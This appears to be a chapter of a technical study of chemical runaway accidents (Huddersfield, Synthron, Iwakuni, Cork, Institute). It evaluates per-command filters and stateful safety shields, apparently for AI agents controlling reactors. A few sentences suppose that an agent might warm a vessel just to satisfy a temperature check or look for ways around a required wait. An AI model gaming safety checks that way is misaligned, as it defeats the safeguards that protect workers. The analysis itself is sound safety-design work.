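On Sunday 9 June 1996, the temperature of batch 123 was erratic before the NSA went in, reaching about 48 °C while the amine dissolved. The operators cooled the mixture to about 35 °C and started the feed. The temperature dipped to 30 °C, then climbed to 50 °C as more NSA went in. They stopped the feed, cooled the mixture too far, and restarted the feed at 25 °C. The cold NSA brought the mixture down to about 21 °C. The temperature then rose to 60 °C over about an hour, the last value on the chart.

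Shortly afterwards, the pressure burst the reactor. The lid flew about 150 metres into an office wall, and the body of the vessel broke through the concrete floor. The explosion injured nobody, probably because few people were on site at half past nine on a Sunday morning. Partington and Waldram list costs totalling £2.7 million.

### Constant feed, slower reaction

Cooling the mixture slowed the reaction but not the feed. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a rule of thumb that the rate of a reaction doubles with every 10 °C rise. By this rule, a reaction at 21 °C runs at a little under 40% of its speed at 35 °C. If the feed continues unchanged, unreacted NSA accumulates until its higher concentration makes up for the lower temperature. A cold feed makes this worse because the slowed reaction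 produces too little heat to offset the feed's cooling effect, so the mixture cools further.

Partington and Waldram measured the effect in a one-litre calorimeter. When they added the NSA at 50 °C, about 17% of the reaction heat came out after the feed had ended. The share rose to about 28% at 40 °C and about 80% at 30 °C. The instructions permitted temperatures as low as 30 °C, so an operator could have followed them and still finished the feed before most of the heat was released.

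Unreacted NSA keeps its energy while it is cold and releases it when the mixture warms. By the same rule of thumb, a given mixture reacts about fifteen times as fast at 60 °C as at 21 °C. Accumulation speeds up the release further. The rate law that best fitted the laboratory data was

r = k(T)·[amine]·[NSA]²

where k(T) rises with temperature and the brackets denote concentrations. Twice as much unreacted NSA therefore reacts four times as fast at the same temperature. Cooling has no comparable acceleration.

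With only an upper temperature limit, this batch would have appeared safest when it was coldest. At 21 °C, the mixture was 19 degrees below the 40 °C limit. An alarm at that limit would not have sounded until the mixture warmed back up, when the NSA was already in the vessel.

### The missing 34 kilowatts

The factory relied on manual control and kept few records, so the investigators had to reconstruct the batch with a computer model. The operators had reportedly added 75% of the NSA in 2 hours and 15 minutes. A normal five-hour feed would have added 45% in that time. In the model, about 30% of the NSA was still unreacted at that point. Partington and Waldram do not specify whether this means 30% of the whole charge or 30% of the NSA added by then, which would be about 23% of the whole charge.

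But this accumulation did not reproduce the recorded temperatures. To heat the simulated batch from 21 to 60 °C in an hour, the investigators had to add about 34 kW from another source for the whole hour. If the vessel held 3 tonnes of mixture with a heat capacity of 1.5 kJ/(kg·K), which is only a guess, 34 kW would account for about 27 of the 39 degrees without cooling.

Partington and Waldram think the heat may have come from steam entering the jacket through a valve that was left open or leaking badly. They could not rule out other sources, such as water entering the vessel, which releases heat when it mixes with concentrated sulphuric acid. A stopped stirrer is an unlikely explanation, because there was good evidence that it had run normally. Deposits on the wall do not explain the discrepancy either, since the investigators estimated the heat transfer from the factory's temperature chart.

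The AIChE bulletin reports that the accumulation "might not have been sufficient", while Partington and Waldram state that it could not account for the severity of the runaway. Their firmer conclusion depends on estimated feed rates and heat transfer, and the factory did not log the temperature of the cooling water, so some of the 34 kW may be an error in the model. Still, the best reading of the evidence is that overcooling left the batch vulnerable and that something else probably heated it.

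Accident statistics are weak evidence of how often overcooling matters. Barton and Nolan, in *Incidents in the Chemical Industry Due to Thermal-Runaway Chemical Reactions*, classified 189 British runaways from 1962 to 1987 and attributed only one to accumulation at too low a temperature. But they assigned each incident a single prime cause, and they might well have classified the Huddersfield explosion under another cause on their list, such as a steam valve that stayed open or leaking equipment. They also warn that the figures have no statistical significance, because companies did not report every incident.

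### The second reaction

Most of the pressure came from gas that the diazonium salt releases when it decomposes, not from the intended reaction. According to European Commission guidance, the heat released when unreacted material later reacts can start such a decomposition, so this heat matters even when the vessel could withstand it.

Partington and Waldram tested this in a calorimeter that loses very little heat. They first prepared the diazonium salt under normal conditions and warmed it in steps. Sustained self-heating began at about 56 °C and lasted roughly two and a half hours. It became violent only at the end, when the temperature reached 301 °C. They estimate that the pressure in a sealed test vessel 70% full would have reached several hundred bar.

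In another test, NSA was injected into the amine solution at 30 °C. The intended reaction heated the mixture enough to set off the decomposition, and the whole sequence took about ten minutes. The decomposition was much the same in both tests, but in this one the main reaction had quickly heated the mixture past the temperatures at which decomposition is slow. For this process, the upper limit on the cooling-failure temperature therefore has to be well below the range where decomposition becomes fast, rather than at the boiling point.

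A batch with no unreacted NSA is still hazardous because the product itself can decompose. Partington and Waldram calculated that after a normal five-hour feed at 35 °C, the decomposition would take just over 10 hours to reach its maximum rate. An extra heat input of only 5 kW reduced this to about 3.5 hours. A stateful shield that tracked only unreacted reagent would report such a batch as safe while a small steam leak heated it.

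### Three checks on the same commands

The table gives judgements on how three checks would have handled batch 123. The per-command filter allows any portion up to one drum, any flow the orifice plate allowed and any temperature setpoint from 30 to 40 °C. The minimum dosing temperature stops the feed whenever the mixture is below 30 °C. The accumulation estimate stops the feed when unreacted NSA exceeds 20% of the whole charge. The 20% limit is a rough choice, because Steensma and Westerterp found no easy guide to how much accumulation is acceptable. However, accumulation peaked at 10 to 20% in their simulated batches that just avoided overheating.

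| Step | Per-command filter | Minimum dosing temperature | Accumulation estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the feed at 35 °C | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Continue as the mixture heats to 50 °C | Allows | Allows | Probably allows |
| Cool the mixture, overshooting to 25 °C | Allows | Does not apply | Allows |
| Restart the feed at 25 °C | Allows | Blocks | Allows at first, then stops the feed |
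| Add more NSA as the mixture warms past 30 °C | Allows | Allows again | Blocks |

The per-command filter would have failed at the restart, because it would have accepted both the flow and the portion. Its lower limit on the setpoint would not have helped, since the overcooling was unintentional. A tighter flow limit, set to the normal rate of one fifth of the charge per hour, would have let in at most 45% of the NSA instead of 75%. This would have reduced the accumulation, but the filter would still have allowed dosing at 21 °C.

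A limit on the measured temperature could also have helped indirectly. If it had stopped the feed at 40 °C instead of 50 °C, the operators would have needed less cooling and might not have cooled the batch too far. The investigators' simulation included a trip that acted on the feed when the temperature was outside 25 to 36 °C, but they do not mention whether the factory had one. If it did, the trip either failed or someone bypassed it, because the feed ran at temperatures well above and well below that range.

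The minimum dosing temperature is the simplest effective check in this case. It requires only a thermometer and no record of earlier commands, and it would have blocked the restart. Most of the accumulated NSA was probably added after the restart, because NSA reacts quickly at 50 °C, but the published account does not give the amounts added before and after.

The minimum temperature is harder to choose because the calorimeter results show that 30 °C is too low for a batch that stays there, while 40 °C would leave a smaller margin below the decomposition temperature. A slower feed would reduce the accumulation without raising the temperature, so it makes sense to set the temperature and feed rate limits together. In its guidance, HSE accordingly asks companies to define a reaction's temperature, cooling conditions and addition time.

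A minimum dosing temperature also cannot distinguish a normal batch at 30 °C from one that is heating through 30 °C towards a runaway. If unreacted NSA has already built up in the vessel, the check blocks the feed while the mixture is cold, then allows it again once that NSA starts to react and heat the mixture. An agent may even warm the vessel to satisfy the check, with the same risk as in the Grignard example.

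An accumulation estimate can distinguish the two batches. *An early warning criterion for semibatch reactors*, by Maestri, Rota and Copelli, describes a system that calculates the conversion of the added reagent from the temperatures and flows of the feed and coolant, without a model of the reaction rate. It also calculates the temperature the mixture could reach if the remaining reagent reacted. When the batch departs from its target behaviour, the system stops the feed if that temperature is too high or if conversion is below a threshold, for example 90%. In batch 123, conversion of the added NSA would have fallen to 60 or 70%, depending on how one reads the 30% accumulation. The system would probably have stopped the feed well before conversion fell that far, though the factory lacked the cooling water records it needs.

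The estimate has to control the flow continuously because one drum was a quarter of the charge. If a check counted a whole drum as unreacted, the first drum of every batch would exceed the 20% limit.

A steam leak into the jacket, or water entering the acid, could distort an estimate based on heat, as the heat of mixing could in the Grignard example. An estimate based on the reaction rate and a log of doses would not mistake this heat for heat from the reaction, but it depends on accurate rate constants. A shield could run both estimates and treat a disagreement between them as a warning. After the explosion, the investigators used a similar comparison to infer the missing 34 kW.

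No check on commands could have stopped a leaking valve, because a leak involves no command. HSE's leaflet suggests a heating medium that cannot get hot enough to decompose the mixture, which for this process would mean warm water instead of steam. The rebuilt factory had a pump to meter the NSA, load cells to weigh the reactor and head tank, and automatic trips. The decomposition was so fast that a pressure vent would have needed to be impossibly large, so the designers gave the reactor two large bottom outlets. If the temperature left its defined limits, the plant could drop the whole batch into a quench tank before the decomposition took hold.

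## Heat released faster than it is removed: Synthron 2006 and Iwakuni 2012

The Huddersfield batch was vulnerable because it held unreacted reagent. Two later accidents resulted more from inadequate cooling. At the Synthron factory in North Carolina in 2006, a reaction started as intended but produced heat faster than the condenser could remove it. At a chemical plant in Iwakuni, Japan, in 2012, stirring stopped in a vessel of liquid that had been giving off a little heat for hours. The upper part of the liquid then warmed for an hour and a half until the vessel burst.

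Synthron and Iwakuni both involved cumulative heat load, but the two problems need different checks. At Synthron the problem was power, because the reaction at its peak released heat faster than the condenser could remove it. At Iwakuni the heat output was small at first, but almost none of it left the upper liquid. Each degree of warming made the next one come sooner, so the problem was how much time remained.

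### A 12% larger batch

Synthron made acrylic polymers for paints and powder coatings in a 1,500-gallon reactor. In the standard recipe, operators loaded part of the monomer (the small molecules that link into a polymer) with solvent and heated the mixture to its boiling point. They then pumped in an initiator to start the reaction. Once this first charge had reacted, they slowly added the rest of the monomer with more initiator. The reaction heat boiled the solvent, and a water-cooled condenser returned the vapour to the reactor as liquid.

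According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007), a customer had ordered 12% more polymer than a standard batch would produce. To avoid running two half-size batches, the superintendent scaled the recipe up to 6,080 pounds and put almost all the extra monomer into the first charge. The plant was also short of a solvent that boils at 81 °C, so the managers replaced half the shortfall with one that boils at 111 °C and ran the batch with slightly less solvent overall.

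The extra monomer was 12% of the batch but a much larger share of the first charge, so the reactor held 45% more monomer than usual when the reaction started. (The two figures imply that the first charge normally contained only about a quarter of the monomer.) The monomer concentration was 27% higher, and the mixture boiled almost 5 °C hotter. In the investigators' calorimeter tests, these changes raised the peak heat output to at least 2.3 times that of the standard recipe. By HSE's rule of thumb, a rise of 5 °C speeds up a reaction by about 40%, and 45% more monomer reacting 40% faster gives about twice the heat output. The higher concentration probably explains the rest.

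The managers asked the plant's chemist to review the solvent change, and the chemist estimated that it would raise the boiling point by about 1 °C. But the review left out the extra monomer, which was most of the problem.

Thirty years of scale, rust and sediment had probably reduced the condenser's capacity by at least 25%. Nobody had documented that capacity. A previous manager had scaled up recipes by trial and error, increasing the batch until the condenser was close to flooding or the reactor neared another limit. The modified batch released 2.3 times as much heat as the standard batch. With three quarters of the cooling, it would overload the condenser if the standard batch had used more than a third of the clean capacity. The standard batch probably had, because the manager had sized batches close to the equipment's limits.

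After pumping in the initiator, the senior operator watched the liquid returning from the condenser through a sight glass. The flow was at first weaker than he expected, then rose to what looked normal. Several minutes later, vapour began hissing out of the manway, the reactor's access hatch. The flow showed how much heat the condenser was removing, not how much the reaction was producing. Once a condenser reaches its capacity, the flow stops rising even if the reaction speeds up, so it can look normal during a runaway.

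The condenser could not handle all the vapour, so the pressure rose. Because a liquid boils at a higher temperature under pressure, the mixture became hotter and reacted still faster. Operators had secured the manway with only four of its 18 clamps, and it began to leak at less than a third of the reactor's rated pressure. The senior operator went back in wearing a respirator and turned on emergency cooling water, but the building exploded less than 30 seconds after he left. The explosion killed one worker and injured 14 people.

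A per-command filter could have stopped this batch by limiting the first charge to, say, 20% above the recipe. A 20% limit on total batch size would have allowed it, and so would a limit on the quantity in the reactor, which held only 4,500 pounds when it failed, less than a finished batch. But a limit on the first charge fails when several smaller changes coincide. If the monomer is 20% over the recipe, the boiling point is 3 °C higher and the condenser has lost a quarter of its capacity, the ratio of heat output to available cooling nearly doubles.

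A stateful shield would have to evaluate these changes together before allowing the initiator to be added. It would need a record of the vessel's contents, a calorimeter measurement of how fast such a mixture releases heat, and a recent test of the condenser. Before the initiator went in, the operators could still have added solvent or removed some of the charge. Afterwards, they depended on emergency cooling or on injecting a chemical that stops polymerisation, and the plant had no system for injecting one. The Grignard example's cap on the cooling-failure temperature would not have distinguished this batch from a normal one, because the standard recipe also starts with the whole first charge unreacted and at its boiling point.

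Comparing heat output with cooling at a single operating point can also mislead. *Oscillatory thermal instability and the Bhopal disaster* (2010) models the reaction of methyl isocyanate with water, which caused the 1984 gas disaster in India. A diagram of heat production against heat removal predicted that the mixture would settle at about 32 °C, but when the model simulated the reaction over time, with surroundings at 19 °C, the temperature ran away. A shield is therefore safer if it simulates the whole reaction rather than only checking that heat production and removal balance at some temperature.

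### The change at Morton

Another company, Morton International, had given up gradual addition altogether in making a yellow fuel dye from two reactants. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident*, Morton's researchers in England added one of the reactants in four portions and let each react before adding the next. To reduce workers' exposure to one of the chemicals, staff at the plant in Paterson, New Jersey, began in late 1989 to load everything at the start and heat it in stages. Operators could then no longer limit the heat by stopping the feed, and had to rely on adjusting steam and cooling-water valves by hand.

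In 1996 the plant moved the process to kettles twice as large and increased the batch by about 9%, which left roughly 10% less cooling surface per gallon. About 20% of earlier batches had overheated, and three of the first six batches in the larger kettles did. In April 1998 a batch became too hot for the cooling to control. The dye began to decompose, and the explosion injured nine workers.

The earlier overheating was direct evidence that the process had little spare cooling capacity, but the managers did not investigate it. A shield that cleared its record after every batch would have discarded that evidence.

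### Four reactors on one chiller

The condenser at Synthron served one reactor. In an automated laboratory, several reactors may share a chiller, and a dose that is safe for its own vessel can overload the chiller when other reactors are running. In an invented example, four 5-litre reactors share a chiller that can remove 400 W, and a separate agent controls each reactor. Each dose takes an hour to add and releases 150 W if it reacts as the pump adds it. Each vessel's jacket can remove 180 W, so a per-command filter allows any dose that releases less than that.

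| Minute | Dose requested | Per-command filter | Total heat if all doses run | Shared limit of 400 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reactor A | Allows | 150 W | Allows |
| 10 | Reactor B | Allows | 300 W | Allows |
| 20 | Reactor C | Allows | 450 W | Holds until minute 60 |
| 30 | Reactor D | Allows | 600 W | Holds until minute 70 |

If all four doses run when requested, by minute 70 the reactions will have released 420 kJ more than the chiller can remove. If warming the vessels and coolant together by 1 K takes 60 kJ, the whole system ends up about 7 K warmer. Many reactions would tolerate that, but any unreacted reagent would react about 60% faster in all four vessels while the chiller was already overloaded. Reactors A and B would warm even though their own agents had sent no further commands.

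The shared limit delays the end of the last dose from minute 90 to minute 130. A better scheduler could let reactor C start on request at 100 W and reactor D start at minute 60, and finish all the doses by minute 120. Controllers that slow a feed to stay within a cooling limit already exist for single reactors, but here the limit has to apply across all four.

A live reading of the chiller's load would not be enough to enforce the limit. Suppose only reactor A is running and the other three agents all request doses within the same minute. The reading is 150 W, and each new dose on its own would bring the total to 300 W. Checking each request against the reading would allow all three, because none of the new doses has released heat yet. The agents therefore need to share one shield that reserves 150 W for each dose as soon as it approves the dose.

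The shield should free that cooling only when there is evidence that the dose has reacted. If the reaction in A started late, a timer would free the 150 W after an hour even though all of the reagent was still there. If the reagent then reacted within ten minutes, it would release heat at 900 W, more than twice the chiller's capacity, and the chiller would be overloaded even if the other reactors were idle. The shield therefore has to cap the unreacted reagent in each vessel as well as enforce the shared limit.

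The 400 W cooling capacity also needs regular testing, for instance with an electric heater of known power in the coolant loop. If deposits reduced the capacity by a quarter, as they did at Synthron, two doses would use all of it. If the chiller failed, all four reactors would lose cooling at once, so a prediction of what happens after a cooling failure has to cover all four together.

### Iwakuni: stirring that depended on an interlock

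The Mitsui Chemicals plant at Iwakuni made resorcinol, an ingredient in tyre adhesives. In one step, it blew air through a liquid hydrocarbon at 96 °C for about 40 hours to make organic peroxides, which slowly decompose at that temperature and give off heat. Cooling coils removed the heat, but only from the lower part of the reactor. The reactor had no mechanical stirrer, so it relied on the rising air bubbles to circulate liquid from the top down to the coils.

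Mitsui Chemicals (2013) published the findings of an investigation committee of four outside specialists. Japan's National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health ran its own tests and reached the same conclusion about the cause (*Chemical plant explosion caused by runaway reaction after stirring was suspended*). The main events took less than three hours.

| Time | Action | Reason | Result |
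|---|---|---|---|
| 23:32 | Staff start an emergency shutdown | The site's steam supply failed | Nitrogen replaces air, and emergency water enters the coils |
| 23:52 | The utilities plant raises the water pressure | The reactor was not cooling | The temperature starts to fall from 97.7 °C |
| 0:40 | The operator releases the interlock | He wanted to return to the normal cooling water | The water changes, but the nitrogen and the stirring stop |
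| 1:38 | He adds water at the top | High-temperature alarms had sounded at 104 °C | The temperature keeps rising |
| 2:11 | The air compressor starts | He wanted to restore stirring | The pressure is already rising |
| 2:15 | | | The reactor bursts |

The explosion killed one person. The committee counted 25 injured and the institute 23.

The reactor had seven thermometers: two in the gas, two in the upper liquid and three in the lower liquid, among the coils. One of the lower three controlled the cooling, and the interlock also relied on a thermometer in that area. While the nitrogen flowed, the upper and lower liquid had the same temperature. From 0:44 the upper liquid warmed while the lower liquid continued to cool. The operator had changed the water because the reactor was cooling too slowly, and the reading he was following kept falling.

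The committee's flow simulation showed that the upper liquid was almost still within 15 minutes of the nitrogen stopping. The warm liquid was lighter and stayed on top, so natural convection could not carry it down to the coils. A rule requiring only that the control temperature stay below 100 °C would have been satisfied while the runaway developed a few metres higher up.

Several of the operator's actions were reasonable on their own. He was right to request more water pressure, and it worked. He had seen the circulating water cool the reactor quickly in normal batches, which gave him a reason to prefer it. But in those batches, 1,600 cubic metres of air an hour also stirred the contents strongly, whereas the emergency system supplied only 700 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. Weak stirring may have caused much of the slow cooling, in which case changing the water was the wrong remedy.

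The operator's decision to release the interlock is harder to defend, because he did not follow the prescribed procedure. But the manual gave no safe temperature for release and no indication that release would stop the nitrogen. He knew of the connection but did not think of it at the time. The main control screen did not show the nitrogen flow, and no alarm signaled that it had stopped.

When the alarms sounded, he thought only the gas was getting hotter, and he added 340 kg of water an hour. If the upper liquid weighed 50 tonnes, which is a guess, this would have cooled it by only about 1 K an hour. He realised at 1:45 that the nitrogen had stopped. Using the compressor was then a sensible way to restore stirring, but starting it took another 26 minutes.

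Many per-command filters would allow a change of cooling water. A simple rule could have blocked the interlock release until a supervisor approved it, but the supervisor would have needed to know the consequences. A shield can predict them only if its model includes the interlock's logic. Here, releasing the interlock stopped the nitrogen, and without nitrogen the coils no longer cooled the upper liquid.

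### Time to maximum rate

For the second kind of heat load, engineers use the time to maximum rate, which is how long a mixture takes to reach its fastest self-heating if no heat leaves it. This time gets shorter as the starting temperature rises. *Thermal risk assessment in chemical processes*, from the instrument maker NETZSCH, defines TD24 as the starting temperature at which the time is 24 hours. *Assessment of runaway probability*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, uses the time to maximum rate to judge how likely a runaway is, because a slow one leaves time to regain control.

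After the accident, Mitsui measured how fast the peroxide mixture heated itself in a calorimeter that loses almost no heat. The committee fitted the results with

ln(dT/dt) = 45.808 − 17,831/T

where T is in kelvin and dT/dt is the temperature rise in kelvin per minute. At 96 °C, or about 369 K, the rate is 0.083 K per minute, or 5 K per hour. With each further 7.6 K, the rate grows by a factor of about 2.7. This interval, b, is T²/17,831. For a rate s that grows exponentially with temperature, the time to maximum rate is approximately

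TMR ≈ b/s

At 96 °C this gives 7.6/0.083, or about 93 minutes. The same calculation gives the following times for other temperatures.

| Starting temperature | Self-heating at the start | Time to maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 °C | 0.3 K per hour | 25 hours |
| 80 °C | 0.6 K per hour | 13 hours |
| 96 °C | 5 K per hour | 93 minutes |
| 104 °C | 14 K per hour | 35 minutes |
| 120 °C | 94 K per hour | 6 minutes |

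At Iwakuni, 95 minutes passed between the loss of nitrogen and the explosion. The close agreement is partly luck, because the liquid took some time to stop circulating. Mitsui also prepared its sample after the accident to match the reactor's contents and heating history, and an untreated sample heated at a different rate. The institute's sample, which contained less peroxide, took about an hour longer to run away than the reactor did. The table's rows for the two lowest temperatures are extrapolations, because the institute's calorimeter detected self-heating only from 95 °C.

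The test data available before the accident had been much more reassuring. Mitsui had relied on differential scanning calorimetry, which warms a tiny sample steadily and records the heat it gives off. From this, the company assumed that sudden temperature rises occurred only at 150 °C or above. When the institute ran such a test at 10 K per minute, heat appeared at around 110 °C and increased sharply near 150 °C. At that heating rate, a sample passes from 96 to 104 °C in less than a minute, whereas the liquid at Iwakuni took about 50 minutes. HSE's *Chemical reactor safety* recommends choosing from a range of tests, and lists the study of runaway potential as the main use of calorimetry without heat loss. A filter with a fixed limit of 150 °C, based on Mitsui's test data, would have missed the hazard.

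A useful rule is to compare the time to maximum rate with the time that people or equipment need to detect and correct a fault. The Iwakuni operator took 65 minutes to notice the loss of stirring and another 26 to start the compressor, 91 minutes in all. This delay left almost no margin at 96 °C, whereas at 80 °C it would have used about an eighth of the available time.

Mitsui's new procedure allows staff to release the interlock only when the liquid is at or below 80 °C and the gas contains no more than 1% oxygen. This permissive would have blocked the release at 0:40, when the control thermometer read 96.1 °C. But the reactor had cooled by only 1.6 K in the previous 44 minutes. At that rate, the operator would have had to wait about seven hours, and an operator or agent under pressure to finish may look for a way to avoid the wait. Mitsui therefore also planned to extend the cooling coils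 to the top of the still liquid and to keep the nitrogen flowing after a release.

A permissive that used only the lower thermometer could also fail, because if stirring stopped for another reason, the lower liquid could cool below 80 °C while the upper liquid approached runaway. The company decided to connect four thermometers in the liquid to the interlock, so that any one of them could trigger it, and to add an alarm for loss of the stirring gas.

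Some heating limits depend on time as well as temperature. Gyenes and Carson, in *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories*, describe a chemical plant in Mississippi that shut down a distillation column in 2002 with about 1,200 gallons of nitrotoluene inside. From 5 October, steam leaking through closed valves heated the bottom of the column for about a week, until it reached about 232 °C. The column exploded on 13 October. The plant had a rule against exceeding 201 °C for more than an hour in a batch process with the same chemical, but had not applied it to this column. To enforce that rule, a shield would have had to track how long the liquid had been above 201 °C, even while the equipment was shut down and receiving no commands.

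## Steps left out or taken in the wrong order: Cork and West Virginia, 2008

At Synthron and Iwakuni, the operators knew what was in the vessel but could not remove the heat. Two accidents in 2008 happened because operators carried out a step in the recipe without first completing the steps it depended on. In April, operators at a pharmaceutical plant in Cork, Ireland, added a reactant to a vessel that had no solvent in it. In August, operators at a pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, fed unstable waste into a nearly empty vessel that should already have held hot solvent.

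### Cork: a reactant without its solvent

Corden Pharma made chemicals to order. To make one of them, it combined picoline-N-oxide (PNO) with diethylcarbamoyl chloride (DECC) in acetone to produce a salt, then converted the salt into the product in a second reactor. Gakhar, Rowe and colleagues list the steps in *Runaway Chemical Reaction at Corden Pharmachem, Cork*. Operators filled the reactor with nitrogen, rinsed it with 100 litres of acetone and sent the rinse to waste. They loaded 566 kg of molten PNO, tested it for water and renewed the nitrogen. Next they added 1,020 litres of acetone and cooled the mixture to between 15 and 25 °C. Finally, they added 702 kg of DECC over 45 to 60 minutes, keeping the mixture below 40 °C.

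On the night of 28 April, the operators added DECC to the PNO without the 1,020 litres of acetone. At about 1:25 a.m. a runaway reaction bent the reactor and forced its contents out through the access hatch and a chute for loading solids. The accident killed one operator and seriously injured another. Gakhar and Rowe's firm investigated it with Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, but they never found out why the acetone was missing.

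Acetone takes no part in the reaction, but it absorbs heat. In a normal batch, acetone makes up nearly half the mass by the time half the DECC has been added. It also boils at about 56 °C, which normally limits how hot the mixture can get. Without acetone, the mixture thickens as the salt forms, so it mixes poorly and transfers less heat to the jacket. The salt also decomposes at a lower temperature and more violently because no solvent dilutes it.

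The investigators measured these effects by repeating the reaction in a calorimeter without acetone and with half the DECC. They started at 44 °C, their estimate of the lowest likely temperature of the batch when the DECC went in. The table compares their results with those of tests done before the accident.

| | With acetone, all the DECC | Without acetone, half the DECC |
|---|---|---|
| Heat of reaction per mole of DECC | 33 kJ | 53 kJ |
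| Adiabatic temperature rise | 41 K | 92 K |
| Unreacted DECC at the end of the feed | 30% | None |
| Temperature at which the salt begins to decompose | 71.5 °C | 44 °C or lower |

For the last figure, the investigators put the salt from their own test into a second calorimeter, which loses very little heat. The salt began to decompose at once, at 44 °C, and reached 122 °C and 18 bar. Another decomposition, probably of leftover PNO, began at about 159 °C. They stopped the test when the pressure passed 26 bar, because the test cell might have burst. The reactor at Cork had a design pressure of 6 bar.

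In a normal batch at 40 °C, if the cooling failed with 30% of the DECC unreacted, the reaction could heat the mixture by about 12 K, to 52 °C, well below the 71.5 °C at which the salt decomposes. Without acetone, the reaction of half the DECC could heat the mixture from 44 to 136 °C if no heat escaped. The decomposing salt could easily heat it by the further 23 K needed to set off the PNO. In the second test, the salt heated the sample by 78 K, even though the test cell absorbed nearly half of the heat.

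A cap on unreacted reagent, like the one in the Grignard example, might not have stopped this batch. In the calorimeter without acetone, the DECC reacted as fast as it was added, so less of it accumulated than in a normal batch, and the cooling-failure temperature was about equal to the actual temperature. But the ceiling fell from 71.5 °C to 44 °C or below. A shield therefore has to calculate the ceiling from what is in the vessel, because a fixed value from the recipe would be too high without the solvent. Gakhar and colleagues also think that DECC may have formed a separate layer in the real reactor and then reacted all at once. A cap could then have helped, but only if the shield could detect the unreacted layer.

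The command to add 702 kg of DECC was correct for that stage of the recipe. A per-command filter could have blocked it only by also blocking it in every normal batch, as with portion twenty-one in the opening example.

A live temperature reading could have stopped it, because the mixture was at 44 °C or more instead of between 15 and 25 °C. But this would have been partly luck, since the batch was too warm because it lacked the acetone, which normally cools it considerably. An agent blocked by the temperature check might cool the PNO to 25 °C and try again. The PNO, which is added molten, might solidify first. If it did not, the check would pass, and adding half the DECC could still heat the mixture to about 117 °C.

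### Institute: waste before solvent

The Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, made methomyl, an insecticide. Its solvent recovery system left a liquid waste that normally contained up to about 22% methomyl. Before the plant could burn this waste as boiler fuel, it had to reduce the methomyl to about 0.5%. It did so in a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater, where the waste flowed into hot solvent and the methomyl decomposed, giving off heat and gas.

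This process was safe only if the vessel was hot. At 135 °C the methomyl decomposed quickly enough not to build up, but in a cold vessel it accumulated, as the acid did in the overcooled batch at Huddersfield. The solvent heated and diluted the incoming waste and absorbed the heat of decomposition.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes the start-up of 28 August, the first with a new control system and a new residue treater. At about 4 a.m. an operator opened the waste feed by hand. The table compares the required conditions with the actual ones.

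| Required before feeding waste | Actual condition | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel about 30% full of clean solvent | Nearly empty | Written procedure, possibly an interlock |
| Liquid circulating through the heater | Pump off until 6:14 p.m. | Interlock, bypassed |
| Solvent at 135 °C | No hot solvent in the vessel | Interlock, bypassed |
| Samples below 0.5% methomyl | No samples taken | Written procedure |

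The Board's report is inconsistent about whether an interlock covered the solvent level. Its detailed list of interlocks covers temperature, pressure and circulation, but a later passage also mentions level. Either way, the circulation interlock would probably have kept the feed closed, because a pump cannot circulate liquid from a nearly empty vessel.

The staff had a practical reason to bypass the temperature interlock. Several operators told the Board that the heater could only reach about 130 °C. In earlier start-ups, some of them had bypassed the interlock and begun feeding waste when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cold. The heat of decomposition then warmed the mixture the rest of the way. This worked because the vessel already held solvent nearly hot enough.

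Contractors had bypassed the circulation interlock while installing the control system, and nobody restored it. Bypassing a safety interlock was supposed to require a password, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so operators could override troublesome safeguards during start-up. The staff could not say who had decided to start without solvent.

The bypass removed the temperature limit entirely, although the operators only needed it a few degrees lower. By HSE's rule of thumb, methomyl at 130 °C decomposes at about 70% of its speed at 135 °C. At 62 °C, roughly the vessel's temperature that evening, it decomposes at less than a hundredth of its speed at 135 °C. The rule is rough over such a wide range, but the difference is still very large. A better override would have lowered the limit to, say, 125 °C for one start-up and then expired. This would have allowed for the weak heater and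 still blocked the feed at 4 a.m.

The operators also wrongly concluded that the plant was not yet making methomyl, because they had opened a centrifuge and found no methomyl crystals. The wrong mix of solvents had kept the methomyl dissolved, and it was passing into the waste. Samples from further along contained up to 4% methomyl, eight times the limit, but nobody acted on the results. The waste eventually contained as much as 40%. A shield with a material balance would have counted the raw materials as converted to methomyl and kept that methomyl on record until a measurement showed where it had gone.

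The waste flowed in at about 1.5 gallons a minute for 14 hours. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the feed was open, so the day operator believed the vessel was empty and did not sample it. At 6:14 p.m. the vessel was about 30% full, at 60 to 65 °C. The operators started the pump, set the controls to heat the liquid and added some hot solvent, but most of the liquid was already waste.

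The temperature rose to 141 °C over nearly four hours. The operator thought the heater was working, because the rise looked like a normal start-up. At 10:25 p.m. a pressure alarm sounded. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a common fault in this unit, and sent two colleagues to check it. The vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m. One of the two died at the scene and the other 41 days later. Six firefighters and two contractors received treatment for possible chemical exposure.

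### The recipes as state machines

A state machine describes a process as a series of stages, with conditions for moving from one to the next. In the tables below, the vessel enters a stage only when there is evidence that the conditions in the middle column are met. These conditions are the permissives for the command in the right column. The commands and most of the limits come from the two plants' procedures, but the requirements for evidence that each material arrived are additions.

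For Cork, the state machine could look like this.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | Command it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Rinse acetone gone, nitrogen in place | Add PNO |
| PNO loaded | 566 kg received, water below 1%, nitrogen renewed | Add acetone |
| Acetone loaded | 1,020 litres received | Cool |
| Cooled | Both thermometers at 15–25 °C | Start adding DECC |
| Dosing | Below 40 °C, acetone still present, stirring and cooling working | Continue adding DECC |

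For Institute, it could look like this.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | Command it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Waste feed closed | Add clean solvent |
| Solvent loaded | About 30% full, all of it from the solvent line | Start circulation |
| Circulating | Flow above its minimum, sample below 0.5% methomyl | Heat |
| Hot | 135 °C, second sample below 0.5%, pressure within its limit | Open the waste feed |
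| Feeding | Temperature, flow and pressure within limits | Continue feeding |

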